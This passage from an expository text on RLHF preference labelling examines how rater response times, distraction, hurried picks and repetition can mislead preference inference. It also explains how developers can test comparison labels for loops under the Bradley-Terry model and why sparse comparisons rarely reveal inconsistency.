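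In this formula, T covers only the time spent deciding. People who rate AI answers also spend time reading them. Suppose reading a and b takes 60 seconds, and reading c and d takes 10. Adding the decision times of 1 and 4 seconds gives totals of 61 and 14 seconds. A program that used these totals would calculate that the preference for c over d is more than four times as strong as the preference for a over b, when it is really a quarter as strong.

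The original theorem is less vulnerable to reading time because it compares picks within a single pair. If reading adds the same 60 seconds to every decision about a and b, the comparison still favors the same answer. Reading time matters only if it differs between decisions where the rater picks a and decisions where she picks b.

Distraction does more harm, although interruptions unrelated to which answer a rater favors can't undo a genuine lead. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that independent noise in response times leaves their conclusions about symmetric models intact, as long as it doesn't systematically reverse the link between time and difference. But interruptions can hide a warning. Take the rater who 55 percent of the time feels +1 for a, and otherwise feels −2. Suppose she needs 2 seconds when the difference is 1 and 1 second when it is 2. Without interruptions, her fastest 45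 picks out of 100 are all for b. If random interruptions add a minute on average, and short ones are the most common, b is expected to stay ahead only through about the fastest 8 percent of her picks. With 12 repetitions, that is one pick, and the developer would probably conclude that she prefers a.

When raters are paid per comparison, the theorem can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. Suppose a rater judges the same pair of answers 100 times. In 40 of them she is in a hurry and picks answer a within 3 seconds because it is longer. In the other 60 she reads both answers, and picks b 45 times and a 15 times. Answer a wins by 55 to 45, and it leads in the running count at every response time. The theorem would therefore imply that she prefers a, although she prefers b by three to one when she reads the answers. The error arises because her quick picks look like strong preferences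 but are shortcuts. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies complicate the interpretation of response times.

Time pressure alone may not be a problem. In an experiment by Davis-Stober and colleagues, people had 4 seconds to decide in some conditions and unlimited time in others. The theorem settled 56 percent of choices with the limit and 57 percent without it, but these percentages don't measure whether it settled them correctly. Each lottery also had only one prize and its probability, which people can read in 4 seconds.

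A developer could discard picks made too quickly for the rater to have read both answers. That would remove the 40 hurried picks in the example, but not the picks of a rater who waits a minute without reading and then clicks. It also requires the normative assumption that a rater who hasn't read the answers can't have a good reason for her choice.

Repetition is another obstacle, because a rater who sees the same two essays 12 times will remember what she picked. This was less of a problem in the common ratio experiment, where people made at least two other choices before they saw the same pair again, and two similar lotteries are easy to forget. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) developed a method for surveys that uses response times to infer the preferences of groups instead of individuals. This suits RLHF better, because each rater could judge a pair only once. But people read at different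 speeds, so if those who prefer b happen to read faster, a developer could mistake their speed for a stronger preference.

### Testing labels for loops

A developer can check comparison labels for loops, as Afriat's test does with purchases. If a rater picks answer a over b, b over c and c over a, no set of scores gives the answer she picked the higher score in all three comparisons.

With noisy choices, one loop proves little. If a, b and c are equally good and the rater tosses a coin each time, she produces a loop 25 percent of the time. If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a loop 13 percent of the time. For any scores, the model also predicts that loops in the two directions are equally common, which in this example means 6.4 percent each. A developer with many independent labels for the same three answers could therefore reject the model if loops in one direction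 were clearly more frequent.

Researchers often look at majorities instead. If someone picks a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time, she should pick a over c at least half the time. Any model with stable scores and symmetric noise implies this rule, which economists call *weak stochastic transitivity*. But *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* explains why a violation doesn't prove that anyone's preferences form a loop. Suppose three raters rank the answers a–b–c, b–c–a and c–a–b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The majorities form a loop, although each rater is consistent. Most RLHF datasets pool labels from many raters, so a loop in the pooled labels may reflect only disagreement between raters.

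Another test does allow for a mixture of rankings. If every choice follows some ranking, the probabilities of picking a over b, b over c and c over a can't add up to more than 2. But errors can push the sum above 2 even when a rater's preferences contain no loop. Suppose a rater always ranks the answers a–b–c but makes a mistake 5 percent of the time on the first two pairs and 25 percent of the time on a and c. The probabilities are then 0.95, 0.95 and 0.25, which add up to 2.15. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit her choices. From the first two pairs, it would predict odds of 361 to 1 for a over c, but the actual odds are 3 to 1.

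If the response-time theorem settles every comparison in a loop, no single ranking with noise that averages zero can explain the loop, provided that larger differences lead to faster decisions. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani examined closed chains of lottery comparisons, such as a–b, b–c and c–a, in the two older experiments. By the majority rule, 21 percent of the chains in one experiment and 15 percent in the other looked like loops. The theorem settled every comparison in 21 and 54 percent of the chains, respectively, and of those, 19 and 14 percent were loops.

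These rates may be higher than usual because both groups of researchers designed their lotteries to study such loops. In the most common loops, people repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then took the original large prize when it was offered again, despite the much lower chance. Raters might do something similar with answer length, accepting one small cut after another and then preferring the full answer to the shortest one. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent such preferences, however many labels the developer collects.

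### Why sparse labels rarely fail

A dataset can contain loops only if its comparisons overlap. Suppose a developer collects two answers to each of 1,000 prompts and one label for each pair. He can always score the winner of each pair above the loser, so every possible set of labels passes the test for loops. Passing is therefore no evidence that the raters had consistent preferences. The same problem arises with purchases when a shopper's income rises and prices stay the same. She could not have afforded her later purchases on her earlier budgets, so no loop can form.

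More answers per prompt make the test stronger. The table shows how often a rater who tosses a coin would pass if she compared every pair of answers to one prompt once:

| Answers to the prompt | Comparisons | Chance that random labels contain no loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 2% |

Comparisons can test a rater's consistency only if they form a cycle. If she compares six answers only in sequence, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, her five choices can't contradict one another. A developer with a fixed budget therefore faces a trade-off. Fifteen labels on 15 different prompts give the reward model data on more topics, while 15 labels covering every pair of six answers to one prompt test whether the rater is consistent. The developer could reserve a small part of the budget for the second kind.

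If a rater judges the same pair twice and picks a different answer the second time, the developer learns that her choices are noisy, but not that the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The model predicts that she will contradict herself 39 percent of the time when the two answers' rewards differ by 1 point.

A developer can also make labels on different prompts comparable by restricting the reward. Suppose he assumes that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its detail and its warmth, with the same weights for every prompt. Noise aside, a rater contradicts this assumption if she picks the answer with one more point of detail and one less of warmth on one prompt, and does the reverse on another, because the first choice implies that detail has the larger weight and the second implies that warmth does. Like the fixed utility function in Afriat's test, the fixed weights make it possible for choices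 in different situations to contradict each other, but they are much harder to defend, since a rater may sensibly want detail in an answer about tax and warmth in one about grief.
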